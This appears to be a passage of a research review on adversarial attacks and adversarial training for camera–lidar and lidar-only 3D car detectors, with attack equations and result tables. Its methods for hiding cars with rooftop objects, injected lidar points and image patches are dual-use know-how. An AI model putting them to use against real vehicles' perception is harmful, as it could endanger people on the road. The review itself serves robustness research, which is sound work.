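To respect these limits, the attack describes each point by its distance $R$, vertical angle $\alpha$ and horizontal angle $\omega$. Its position relative to the sensor is

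$$x = R\cos\alpha\cos\omega,\quad y = R\cos\alpha\sin\omega,\quad z = R\sin\alpha$$

The attacker chooses the angles at random and then uses gradients to adjust only $R$, which slides the point along its beam. For a point straight ahead on a beam that rises by 1 degree, increasing $R$ from 20 to 21 metres moves the point forward by a metre but up by less than 2 centimetres. The attacker has far less control than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where a point could move 0.3 metres in each coordinate. If the attack fails with one set of random angles, the attacker can try another.

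The attack hid 39 per cent of 100 cars from KITTI by adding 20 points, and 99 per cent by adding 200. Most of the increase came within the first 100 points. Distant cars were easier to hide, which Bo Yang and colleagues attributed to nearby cars having more real points. Cars straight ahead were easier to hide than those off to one side, which is especially dangerous because they are the most likely to be hit.

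MVX-Net's design probably helps the attacker, because the image contributes only through the lidar points. A false point above the roof also picks up image features from whatever is behind it, perhaps a building or the sky. False points might do less damage in EPNet or MMF.

The 99 per cent success rate is much higher than the 10 to 15 per cent for Tu and colleagues' lidar-optimised rooftop object, but Bo Yang and colleagues made a new set of points for each car, whereas the rooftop object had to work on every car in the dataset. They also added the points in software, without firing a laser at a sensor. They report no control with randomly placed points, so some of the 99 per cent may reflect a general weakness of MVX-Net to any clutter above a car.

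They did not attack MVX-Net's images, and Cheng and colleagues did not attack the lidar input. The two experiments together show only that an attack on either input alone can succeed against some fusion detectors.

### Which input finds the candidates

The result for a single detector depends on the budgets chosen for its two inputs, so comparing two detectors under the same budgets is more informative. Zhu and colleagues did this with TransFusion and BEVFusion, attacking each with ten-step PGD at every combination of four image budgets and four lidar point budgets.

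TransFusion was more robust when only the images changed, and BEVFusion was more robust when only the points changed. When both changed, BEVFusion tended to do worse. TransFusion's advantage under image attacks also appeared with patches, as these mAP values show:

| Attack on the images | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| PGD, budget of 1 level | 48.7 | 30.7 |
| PGD, budget of 8 levels | 28.3 | 7.5 |
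| New patch for each object in each frame | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Patches that stay on each object through a scene | 58.9 | 49.1 |

(Both kinds of patch were the largest size that Zhu and colleagues tested.)

Zhu and colleagues explain this by how each detector picks candidate locations, which it then refines into boxes. According to them, TransFusion picks candidates using only lidar features, so an image attack cannot remove a car from the candidates. If a lidar attack removes one, the image cannot restore it because image features are used only after this stage. BEVFusion picks candidates from the fused features, so a corrupted image can interfere at this stage, but a good image can partly make up for bad lidar data.

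This would explain why the two detectors have opposite weaknesses. It also suggests that introducing the image at a later stage would make image attacks harder but lidar attacks easier. However, evidence from Cheng and colleagues makes this less clear.

In Cheng and colleagues' test with a patch on a vehicle, TransFusion's confidence fell by 89 per cent, the most of any fusion detector. If TransFusion takes its candidates from the lidar, the vehicle was probably still among them, and the image must have lowered the confidence at a later stage. Finding candidates with lidar therefore offers limited protection when the final score also depends on the image. The result may also differ from Zhu and colleagues' because Cheng and colleagues tested only one vehicle.

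The two groups also describe TransFusion differently. According to Cheng and colleagues, it uses fused features to help select lidar features, so the image may already influence which candidates it considers. By their description, TransFusion differs from BEVFusion only in degree.

The image backbone is another possible cause. If Zhu and colleagues used the usual versions, BEVFusion had a Swin Transformer backbone and TransFusion had a ResNet. Part of BEVFusion's weakness to image attacks may then come from its backbone, although this wouldn't explain why it resisted point attacks better. Zhu and colleagues measured the opposite weaknesses, but the role of the candidate stage is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by attacking two versions of one detector that differ only in how they choose candidates.

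### Physical limits on each sensor

A physical object gives the attacker much more control over the image than over the lidar data. Its surface can have almost any colours, and the camera records them in many pixels. The lidar records only where its beams hit the surface, so the attacker cannot add points where there is no surface. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams, which are a third of a degree apart where they are closest together, in the upper part of its view. At 20 metres that is a gap of about 12 centimetres, so at most about seven rows of beams hit an object 80 centimetres tall.

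An attacker who spoofs the lidar with a laser doesn't need a physical surface and can place points in empty air at whatever distances work best. The high success rate against MVX-Net suggests that this freedom matters a lot. An attacker with digital access to the lidar data would have even more freedom. The lidar branch can therefore look strong in a test with physical objects but weak in one with injected points.

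Researchers disagree about which attack is more practical. Cheng and colleagues argue that manipulating lidar data takes laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer, whereas anyone can print a patch. But Bo Yang and colleagues argue that changing a fusion detector's images is hard in the real world, and that strangely shaped and coloured objects might attract attention. The camera attack currently has better physical evidence, because Cheng and colleagues at least photographed a real patch. A laser attack also has to reach the sensor of a moving vehicle, which the tests on MVX-Net did not attempt. However, a patch attacker still needs detailed knowledge of the network, and the road version of the attack needs a recording of the location.

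Some newer detectors are harder to attack through lidar because they combine sweeps taken over time. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *AdvMTO* that BEVFusion takes six current camera images but ten lidar sweeps, nine of them earlier ones. DeepInteraction takes eleven sweeps. An attacker who injects points into only the latest sweep leaves BEVFusion's nine earlier sweeps unchanged. A patch can corrupt the current front-camera image, and BEVFusion uses no earlier images that could offset the change. A spoofing attack would have to follow the vehicle for several sweeps to match the patch's effect.

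An object that stays in the scene appears in all the lidar sweeps. Cui and colleagues simulate this for a traffic cone, which they model as many small, flat discs with adjustable colours. They calculate which lidar beams would hit the cone from the vehicle's position at each earlier moment, instead of copying the current points into the older sweeps. This choice affected how easily the detectors found an unaltered cone and how strong the attack appeared. Lidar attacks that ignore the earlier sweeps may therefore give misleading results for a detector that uses them.

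The attack by Cui and colleagues also searches for colours more thoroughly than for shapes. It optimises the colours with gradients while holding the shape and lidar data fixed. It then picks the shape from a prepared set of candidates, because some steps in producing and processing lidar data are not differentiable. The results could therefore understate how much damage shape can do. Cui and colleagues keep the detectors' weights fixed, so they do not test whether training would stop the attacks.

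### The weaker branch after adversarial training

Tu and colleagues report testing their detectors after adversarial training only with objects designed to attack both sensors, so their defence experiments do not show which branch was weaker after that training.

The other figures do not settle which branch is easier to attack after adversarial training. On XENITH, the object optimised for both sensors succeeded in 10.82 per cent of tests against the detector with adversarial training and feature denoising. The lidar-optimised object had succeeded in 15.33 per cent against the ordinary detector. If training had repaired only the camera branch, the lidar attack would now be the more successful of the two. But the training scenes also contained the object's lidar points, so the detector could have learned to handle them. A large hidden weakness in the lidar branch is also unlikely, because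 the lidar-optimised object's success rate was only 6 percentage points higher than a random object's.

The training may still have covered the lidar branch less well. On XENITH, using gradients from both branches made the object only 0.17 points more successful than using the camera branch's alone, so the lidar gradients apparently added very little. An object updated this way during training would take on colours and shapes that fool the camera branch, and the detector might rarely be trained on a shape that is especially hard for the lidar branch. Tu and colleagues also added denoising only to the camera branch. The weaker coverage of lidar is an inference from how they trained the detector, and a test could easily prove it wrong.

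Most direct measurements come from 2D detectors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on one input usually made the other more vulnerable. Joint training helped YOLO-Late against attacks on the whole lidar sweep but not against camera attacks, so training doesn't always leave the lidar branch weaker.

In 2D tests on KITTI, Karren Yang and colleagues attacked the camera image and the lidar depth map with the same numerical budget, though equal changes in colour and depth aren't equivalent. The lidar was easier to attack when the detector hadn't been trained on attacks, and also when it had been and fused the inputs using a learned weight for each. Changing the fusion method to an odd-one-out network, also trained on attacks, made the camera slightly easier to attack than the lidar.

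The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would optimise three new objects against an adversarially trained camera–lidar detector, one to attack the camera branch, one to attack the lidar branch and one to attack both. They would also inject points along the lidar's beams, since a detector that has learned to ignore adversarial objects might still fail when points appear in empty air. Running the same attacks on the ordinary detector, and reporting AP on clean data for both detectors, would show whether training had strengthened the weaker branch or only made the other branch the easier one to attack.

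## How lidar networks are attacked and trained

Moving each lidar point by at most 10 centimetres almost disables some detectors, while others lose only a fifth of their accuracy. Part of this difference comes from the attack, because many networks average the points in each small cell of space before processing them, which gives the attacker misleading gradients. Adversarial training depends on strong attacks, so the averaging also makes these networks harder to train and test. Most of the detailed evidence comes from lidar-only detectors, so it is only indirect evidence about the lidar branch of a fusion detector, where the camera can compensate for bad points or add its own errors.

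### Moving, removing and adding points

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, ran three white-box attacks on eight detectors. The first attack moves existing points. It looks for an altered point cloud $X'$ that minimises

$$J(X') = -L_{\mathrm{det}}(X') + \lambda D(X, X')$$

where $X$ is the clean cloud, $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detection loss, $D$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much that size counts. Because of the minus sign, a lower $J$ means a higher loss. Each step is

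$$X' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left(X' - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla J(X')}{\|\nabla J(X')\|_2}\right)$$

The clipping limits each point's straight-line distance from its original position, rather than each coordinate separately. Suppose the budget $\epsilon$ is 5 centimetres and a point has moved 6 centimetres forward and 8 to the left, a distance of 10 centimetres. Clipping halves the movement to 3 centimetres forward and 4 to the left. Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, and tried budgets from 0.5 to 10 centimetres.

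The second attack removes points. It scores each point by the length of its gradient, $\|\partial L_{\mathrm{det}}/\partial p_i\|_2$, and deletes the highest-scoring ones in each of ten rounds. It recalculates the scores every round because a point's importance depends on which others remain. The third attack adds new points where the highest-scoring ones are, then moves only the new points with the same update rule.

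None of these attacks keeps points on the lidar's beams. Zhang and colleagues argue that the changes are still plausible, because range errors shift points, dark surfaces return too few, and other vehicles' lidars can add false ones. But such errors don't normally combine in the way that most misleads a network, so the attacks are better seen as stress tests. They remain common. For example, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in a testing toolkit for lidar networks.

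The table gives mAP for the strongest version of the moving attack, ten-centimetre PGD, and for the other two attacks on KITTI. The added points could move up to 30 centimetres from their starting positions.

| Detector | Input | KITTI, clean | Points moved | 2% removed | 164 added | Waymo, clean | Waymo, points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 42.9 |
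| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 74.4 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 | 46.8 | 36.5 | 48.7 | 68.6 | 57.9 |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 74.9 | 56.2 | 48.3 | 69.3 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 71.0 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 47.5 |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 67.2 | 4.9 | 43.8 | 60.4 | 57.0 | 2.8 |
| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 | 13.6 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 60.1 | 9.8 |
| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 | 10.5 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 61.9 | 7.5 |

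Pillars are cells that run the full height of the scene, so they divide the ground into squares, while voxels divide space into boxes. PointPillars and the two detectors that work directly on points nearly stopped working when an attack moved the points. The four voxel detectors kept most of their accuracy, and removing 2 per cent of the points reduced their accuracy more than moving points did.

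Accuracy on clean data was a poor predictor of robustness. PDV was the most accurate detector on KITTI but lost more accuracy under all three attacks than the simpler SECOND. PDV uses the number of points in a proposed box to calculate its confidence, which may explain why adding or removing points reduced its accuracy so much. The number of parameters didn't predict robustness either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are more robust on Waymo than on KITTI because Waymo's point clouds are denser. The voxel detectors and PV-RCNN were more robust on Waymo, but PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN lost a larger share of their mAP there than on KITTI. Waymo also has far more training data, which could account for some of the improvement in the voxel detectors and PV-RCNN.

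The results for added points suggest that the attack is weak. On KITTI, 3DSSD had an mAP of 45.3 when added points could move up to 10 centimetres, but 59.2 when they could move up to a metre. The larger limit allows every move that the smaller one does, so a good attack should lower mAP at least as much. The search probably moved the points away from where they would have done the most harm.

### Four points in one voxel

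The voxel detectors' apparent robustness to moved points is also partly due to a weak attack. Most of these detectors represent a voxel by the average of its points. Suppose a voxel is 5 centimetres deep and contains four points, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres from its near edge. The network receives only the average, 2.5. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to this average is 0.8. Each point contributes a quarter of the average, so

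$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar p} = 0.2$$

for all four points. The attack therefore moves them together. Suppose it moves them 2.5 centimetres away from the sensor:

| Point | Start | Gradient | After the attack | Voxel after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | 0.2 | 3.5 cm | Original |
| B | 2 cm | 0.2 | 4.5 cm | Original |
| C | 3 cm | 0.2 | 5.5 cm | Next |
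| D | 4 cm | 0.2 | 6.5 cm | Next |

Based on the gradient, there should now be one voxel with an average of 5. But C and D have crossed into the next voxel, so the network receives two occupied voxels with averages of 4 and 6. The attack's calculation did not include this change, and the result may well be harmless. A budget of 10 centimetres is twice the width of SECOND's voxels on KITTI, so many points can cross.

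Averaging gives some protection. If A moves forward by 1 centimetre and B moves back by 1, the average stays the same and the network's output cannot change. However, an attacker could move D alone by 1.5 centimetres into the next voxel. The gradient is the same for all four points and does not account for the boundary, so the attack fails to find such changes, but they may still fool the detector.

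Averaging the points in each voxel may help the attack that removes points. The points in a voxel share its gradient equally, so a lone point gets the full gradient, while each of four points gets a quarter. The attack therefore tends to remove points from voxels that have few. It can easily empty these voxels, which removes them from the network's input.

Zhang and colleagues used SECOND to demonstrate the problem with moved points. When they kept each point in its original voxel after moving it, SECOND retained 98.6 per cent of its clean mAP under a 10-centimetre PGD attack. When they sorted the moved points into voxels again, as a real detector would, it retained 93.8 per cent, and with a budget of 7 centimetres its mAP was slightly higher than on clean data. They then reversed the attack so that it moved points in the direction that should have reduced the loss, and SECOND's mAP fell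 to 70.8 per cent of its clean value.

Which direction worked depended on the size of the voxels. With voxels 20 centimetres wide, the original attack reduced SECOND's mAP to 89.6 per cent of its clean value, while the reversed attack did no harm. The attack moves fewer points out of their voxels when the voxels are large, so the gradient is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues used the reversed direction for the voxel detectors in their other tests, including those in the table above.

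Attacks made on networks that don't average their points avoid these misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues tried attacks made on PointRCNN and on a segmentation network, which labels every point instead of drawing boxes. These are the percentages of clean mAP that each detector retained on KITTI when points moved by up to 10 centimetres:

| Detector | Attack made on the detector itself | Attack made on PointRCNN | Attack made on a segmentation network |
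|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.8 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Part-A² | 75.1 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| PDV | 61.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| PointPillars | 7.3 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| 3DSSD | 19.1 | 55.5 | 62.2 |

SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² lost much more accuracy to attackers without their weights than to white-box attackers, who had them. They still kept about half of their accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues consider voxel detectors generally more robust than point-based ones. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because only the point-based detectors faced effective white-box attacks.

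### Training on weak attacks

Adversarial training uses the same gradients, so a voxel network may train on input changes that do little harm. It can then do well when tested with the same attack but remain vulnerable to a better one.

The adversarial training results for voxel detectors look suspicious because some detectors scored higher under attack than on clean data. Zhang and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and a budget of 5 centimetres, then tested at 10 centimetres. After training, SECOND had an mAP of 85.0 under attack and 65.6 on clean data. PDV and Part-A² also did better under attack, as did SECOND with balanced adversarial focal training, a variant designed to preserve accuracy on clean data. An attack that worked properly should not improve a detector's results, because it could always leave the points where they were.

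One possible reason is that the attack on voxel detectors moves points opposite to the gradient, a direction that would normally reduce the loss. This harmed the detector before training, but it may reduce the loss once training has changed the network. The attack also uses the true boxes to calculate its gradients, so the pattern of moved points contains information about where the objects are, which the network may learn to use. In either case, the 85.0 is not evidence of robustness. A better test would attack the trained SECOND with adversarial points generated using PointRCNN, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

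The results are more believable for detectors that don't average their points. PointRCNN's mAP under attack rose from 10.5 to 38.4 after adversarial training, and 3DSSD's rose from 13.6 to 34.7. PointPillars, which processes each point before combining the points in each pillar, improved from 4.9 to 47.2. Despite these large gains, all three still lost much of their accuracy under attack.

Some networks provide no usable gradient. The detector PIXOR records only whether each voxel contains a point, so moving a point slightly usually leaves the detector's input unchanged. In their 2020 work on lidar-only detectors, Tu and colleagues attacked PIXOR with a genetic algorithm, which tries many objects, keeps the best one, and combines and mutates the others. Each round tested 16 candidates and ran the detector about 100 times for each, or about 1,600 runs in total. Repeating this search at every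 training step would be far too slow.

Fusion detectors with a voxel-based lidar branch have these problems too, so the branch may not be robust even if a white-box lidar attack has little effect.

### Rotating the points first

A defence that needs less computation is to alter the point cloud before the detector processes it. If an attack depends on the exact position of each point within its voxel or pillar, a rotation might undo it. Zhang and colleagues tried rotating the cloud by 22.5 degrees, then rotating the predicted boxes back. They also tried flipping the cloud, enlarging it by 2.5 per cent, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding random noise, keeping a random 95 per cent of the points, and removing outliers.

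Rotation seemed to work best when the attacker did not know about it. Under the 10-centimetre attack, PointPillars retained 59.5 per cent of its clean mAP with rotation and 7.3 per cent without it. Across the eight detectors, rotation raised the average share retained from 47.3 to 59.9 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted the attack to the defence by first applying the same transformation and calculating the gradients on the transformed points. For random noise, which the attacker could not predict exactly, they averaged the gradients over several noisy copies. Under the adapted attack, with rotation as the defence, PointPillars kept only 7.7 per cent of its clean mAP and the eight detectors kept an average of 47.8 per cent, almost the same as with no defence. None of the other transformations gave substantial protection either.

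The transformations helped even less against point removal, since rotating a cloud cannot restore missing points. Without a defence, the detectors kept an average of 62.3 per cent of their mAP. The best transformation, enlarging the cloud, raised this to 63.3 per cent. The test assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence, so the higher figure is probably optimistic.

### The rooftop object without a camera

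In 2020, Tu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects against a newly optimised object and measured how much of the benefit comes simply from training on cars with cargo. Their later work on MMF left both questions open. In the 2020 experiments, they put a mesh on the roofs of cars in KITTI and optimised its shape to hide the cars from four lidar-only detectors. The mesh could be up to 1.4 metres long and wide and 1 metre tall.

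The attack hid 77.3 per cent of the cars that PIXOR had previously found, 80.9 per cent with a version of PIXOR that records the density of points in each voxel, 57.5 per cent with PointPillars and 32.3 per cent with PointRCNN. PointRCNN was the hardest to fool with a rooftop object, although it is one of the easiest to fool by moving points. Tu and colleagues suggest that the rooftop object is less effective against PointRCNN because the network proposes a box from every point. A nearby car has many points, so the object would have to suppress a huge number of boxes, and the attack almost never succeeded close to the sensor.

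Ordinary objects on the roof also hid cars. An unaltered couch hid 23.3 per cent of them from PIXOR. Moving the corners of the couch's mesh by no more than 3 centimetres raised this to 68.6 per cent, and a separate network still classified the shape as a couch.

Tu and colleagues then retrained PIXOR in two ways. In one, they put a randomly generated object on one car in every training scene. In the other, they used adversarial training, restarting from a new random object every 30 steps. They tested both versions with an object optimised afresh against the retrained detector, as well as with altered everyday objects:

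| Object on the roof | Ordinary PIXOR | Trained on random objects | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly optimised, any shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bicycle | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The fall from 77.3 to 10.8 per cent is stronger evidence than the similar figures for MMF because the test used a newly optimised object. The genetic algorithm is also a reasonable test of PIXOR, since it did about as well as a white-box attack on the density version, where both attacks were possible.

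Training with random objects alone produced about 95 per cent of the improvement, so PIXOR's main problem seems to have been that its training data contained too few cars with things on their roofs. Adversarial objects gave a further improvement, clearest for couches and tables. Random objects might help MMF less, because the attack on it relies heavily on colour and random colours may be less useful for training than random shapes.

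A later experiment also points to a shortage of cars with cargo in the training data. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the attack and tested it on five detectors. On KITTI, an undeformed sphere on the roof reduced PointPillars' mAP by 26.3 per cent. The optimised shape from the 2020 method reduced it by 36.3 per cent, and the shape from their improved method by 44.3 per cent. More than half of the damage therefore came from having any large object on the roof.

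With PV-RCNN, the 2020 method's optimised object reduced mAP by only 7.0 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for the plain sphere, perhaps because of misleading gradients again. Luo Cheng and colleagues measured the relative loss of mAP rather than the share of cars hidden, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Tu and colleagues. Luo Cheng's team also 3D-printed an object and showed, in a limited demonstration, that it could work on a small car in front of a real lidar.

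### Do pillars help or hurt?

When Zhang and colleagues tested PointPillars on KITTI with moved points, it lost 93 per cent of its mAP. To find out why, they retrained it with pillar widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, but it did badly at every width. They then changed the network's inputs for each point, which normally include the point's coordinates, its brightness, and its offsets from the pillar's centre and from the average of the points in the pillar.

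| Information about each point | mAP retained, 5 cm budget | mAP retained, 10 cm budget |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and brightness only | 83.8% | 64.3% |
| With offset from the average | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| With offset from the centre | 36.5% | 11.6% |
| With both offsets | 32.9% | 7.3% |

The offsets accounted for most of the weakness, probably because they make small movements look large. Moving a point by 5 centimetres hardly changes a coordinate of 20 metres, but it is a large change to the point's offset from the pillar's centre, which is at most 8 centimetres along each horizontal axis in a pillar 16 centimetres wide. Removing both offsets would make PointPillars much harder to attack in this way, but might reduce its accuracy somewhat.

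Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about pillars. They compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. These are the relative losses of AP for cars on nuScenes:

| Detector | Input | Points moved | Points added | Points removed |
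|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | Pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint (older) | Voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | Voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |

Moving points harmed the voxel detectors much more than the pillar detectors, while adding points did much more harm to the pillar detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that large voxel networks rely on fine details of shape learned from the training data, while pillars smooth some of these details away. They conclude that newer detectors are as vulnerable as older ones, which is broadly fair, though progress varied. PillarNeSt resisted added points far better than PointPillars but was worse with moved ones. FocalFormer3D did better than CenterPoint when points on cars were moved, but for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists both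 lost more than 80 per cent of their AP.

The results for PointPillars conflict, and its pillar encoding alone cannot explain both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lost 93 per cent of its mAP when points were moved and 10 per cent when they were added. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, it lost 10 per cent of its AP for cars when points were moved and 85 per cent when they were added.

Differences between the attacks are a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues' attack tries to raise the whole detection loss, while Chandorkar and colleagues' attack tries to lower a box's confidence and its overlap with the true box. Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attack that moves points partly because it works well on voxel detectors, and the one that adds points because it works well on pillar detectors, so their ranking of the detectors depends partly on these choices. Zhang and colleagues' attack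 has the opposite bias, since its gradients are least reliable for voxel detectors.

The datasets and training may matter too. KITTI's lidar has twice as many beams as nuScenes's, and Chandorkar and colleagues trained their own copy of PointPillars, which had an mAP of only 35.9 on clean nuScenes data. Running both attacks with equal budgets on the same copy of PointPillars, with and without the offsets, would help resolve the conflict. Until then, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the offsets is the best evidence about pillar encoding because it changed one thing at a time, but it applies only to their attack. Pillars can also improve resistance to attack. PIXOR resisted rooftop objects much better when Tu and colleagues replaced its usual voxels with pillars and left the rest of the network unchanged.

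Attacks that don't use gradients avoid some of these biases. Chandorkar and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for harmful changes and reduced AP by less than 3 per cent, which they interpret as strong robustness to black-box attacks. But Zhang and colleagues' transferred attacks, which also need no access to the target's weights, halved the accuracy of some voxel detectors, so the small loss may be due more to that particular search than to robustness.

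*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated spoofing by inserting lidar points recorded from real vehicles into Waymo scenes. Detectors with higher accuracy on clean data were generally more likely to report these phantom vehicles, though they coped better with missing points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the phantom detections to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scenes to give the network more examples. The network learns to accept a car-shaped group of points wherever it appears, which a spoofing attacker can exploit.

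## What adversarial training costs in accuracy on clean data

Self-driving cars will rarely meet an attack, so a small loss of accuracy on clean data can matter more than a large gain under attack. In the experiments on fusion detectors, adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data by between half a percentage point and almost half of the detector's original accuracy. The loss is usually smaller when the training attacks change only a small part of the scene, and training on clean data as well can reduce it further. Some researchers have used adversarial examples to raise accuracy on clean data, but they give little evidence that these detectors resist attacks.

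### Half a point or sixteen

Tu and colleagues report AP on XENITH, apparently for vehicles only, and require an IoU of 0.7. Wang and colleagues report mAP for cars, pedestrians and cyclists on Waymo. These are the percentages on clean data before and after adversarial training:

| Detector | Training attacks | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMF | Rooftop object | 84.64 | about 84.1 | about 0.5 |
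| MMF with feature denoising | Rooftop object | 84.64 | 83.97 | 0.67 |
| YOLO-Early | Whole image | 36.1 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| YOLO-Early | Whole lidar sweep | 36.1 | 30.1 | 6.0 |
| YOLO-Early | Lidar points inside car boxes | 36.1 | 33.8 | 2.3 |
| YOLO-Late | Whole lidar sweep | 35.0 | 29.5 | 5.5 |
| YOLO-Late | Lidar points inside car boxes | 35.0 | 33.1 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training lowered MMF's accuracy on clean data by a tiny amount compared with how much it reduced missed vehicles. The YOLO detectors lost much more accuracy and often became no more robust.

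The YOLO losses look even worse next to the single-sensor results. The camera-only version had an mAP of 32.2 and the lidar-only version 23.8. Adding lidar to the camera raised YOLO-Early's mAP by 3.9 points, but training on whole-sweep lidar attacks then lowered it by 6.0. A developer concerned only with accuracy on clean data would do better to remove the lidar. After training on whole-image attacks, YOLO-Early was less accurate than even the lidar-only version. Of the adversarially trained versions in the table, only those trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes still beat the camera-only detector.

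With 202 test frames, chance could account for a loss of 2 points, but hardly for one of 16.

### Why the costs differ

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data because it teaches the network to ignore faint but useful evidence. For example, a distant car might cover 400 pixels and be, on average, one colour level darker than the road behind it. If each pixel varies randomly by about 5 levels, the average over 400 pixels varies by only 5/√400 = 0.25 levels, so a network can detect the difference reliably. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 2 levels can make the car one level lighter than the road. A network trained against such attacks learns not to rely on the difference, so it may miss the car even on clean data.

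An attack on the whole image can corrupt faint evidence anywhere in the scene. A rooftop object changes only the pixels it covers and the lidar beams that hit it, so the network can still use faint evidence elsewhere.

The lidar results for the YOLO detectors support this explanation, because Wang and colleagues kept the network and the budget the same and changed only where the attacker could move points. Limiting the attacks to car boxes cut the loss in clean accuracy by more than half in both detectors. These attacks also leave the points on most pedestrians and cyclists unchanged, which are two of the three classes in the mAP.

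The loss also depends on the training method, because one gradually changing object is far easier to learn than a new perturbation in every scene. The YOLO networks' adversarial training was also short, so some of their loss may come from unfinished training. The camera-only YOLOv4 lost about as much accuracy on clean data as the fusion detectors, or less, so fusion did not reduce the loss.

These figures don't show which group's methods lose less accuracy, because the tasks, datasets and metrics all differ. MMF with denoising lost 0.8 per cent of its starting accuracy, and YOLO-Early lost up to 45 per cent. But if MMF's AP covers only vehicles, it leaves out any loss on pedestrians, who are smaller and give the network less evidence.

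### Boxes that are too large

Training on whole-image attacks can also make the boxes worse. Wang and colleagues show a clean scene in which YOLO-Late, after this training, draws a box far too large for a car. They call this adversarial overfitting, in which the network's predictions become too conservative because it trained against an unrealistically strong attacker.

Part of the reason may be that the training attack is designed to increase the error in the position and size of the boxes, not to lower the network's confidence. Under such an attack the network can't locate the edges of a car exactly, and a large box is at least likely to contain the car. Nobody has tested this explanation on these detectors, and the evidence for the problem is an illustration, with no count of how often it occurs.

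Oversized boxes lower mAP even when the network finds every car. If the predicted box contains the true one, the IoU is the true area divided by the predicted area. A box that is 20 per cent too wide and 20 per cent too tall has an IoU of 1/1.2² = 0.69, just below the 0.7 that KITTI requires for cars. In 3D, a box only 13 per cent too large in each dimension fails, since 1/1.13³ is also 0.69. If YOLO-Early has the same problem as YOLO-Late, some of the 16 points it lost may come from cars that it found but outlined badly. Measuring mAP at a lower IoU threshold would show how many.

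Wang and colleagues consider an oversized box safe in that it includes the whole car, but they warn that the vehicle can no longer locate the obstacle's edges precisely. For example, if a parked car is 1.8 metres wide and stands 30 centimetres outside the lane, a box that is 50 per cent too wide extends an extra 45 centimetres on each side, so the car seems to block 15 centimetres of the lane. The vehicle may then brake or swerve unnecessarily, endangering anyone behind or beside it. An oversized box can also hide a neighbouring car, because detectors usually discard a box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one.

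### Balancing clean and attacked scenes

One way to reduce the cost is to train on clean and attacked versions of each scene together. Zhang and colleagues do this for lidar-only detectors with balanced adversarial focal training, which adjusts how much each version counts. It calculates the detection loss on the clean scene, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$, and on the attacked one, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and turns them into two numbers that add up to 1:

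$$p_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\mathrm{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\mathrm{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\mathrm{adv}}}},\qquad p_{\mathrm{adv}} = 1-p_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

The version with the lower loss, which is easier for the network, has the higher $p$. Each version then gets a weight

$$\tilde w = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p + \zeta$$

with $\gamma = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.5$. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the final weights $w_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and the network minimises

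$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = w_{\mathrm{clean}}L_{\mathrm{clean}} + w_{\mathrm{adv}}L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

If the loss is 1 on the clean scene and 2 on the attacked one, $p$ is 0.73 and 0.27, respectively. The first weights are then 0.52 and 1.20, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. Without $\zeta$, the clean scene's final weight would be only 0.03, so $\zeta$ keeps the easier version from having almost no effect on training.

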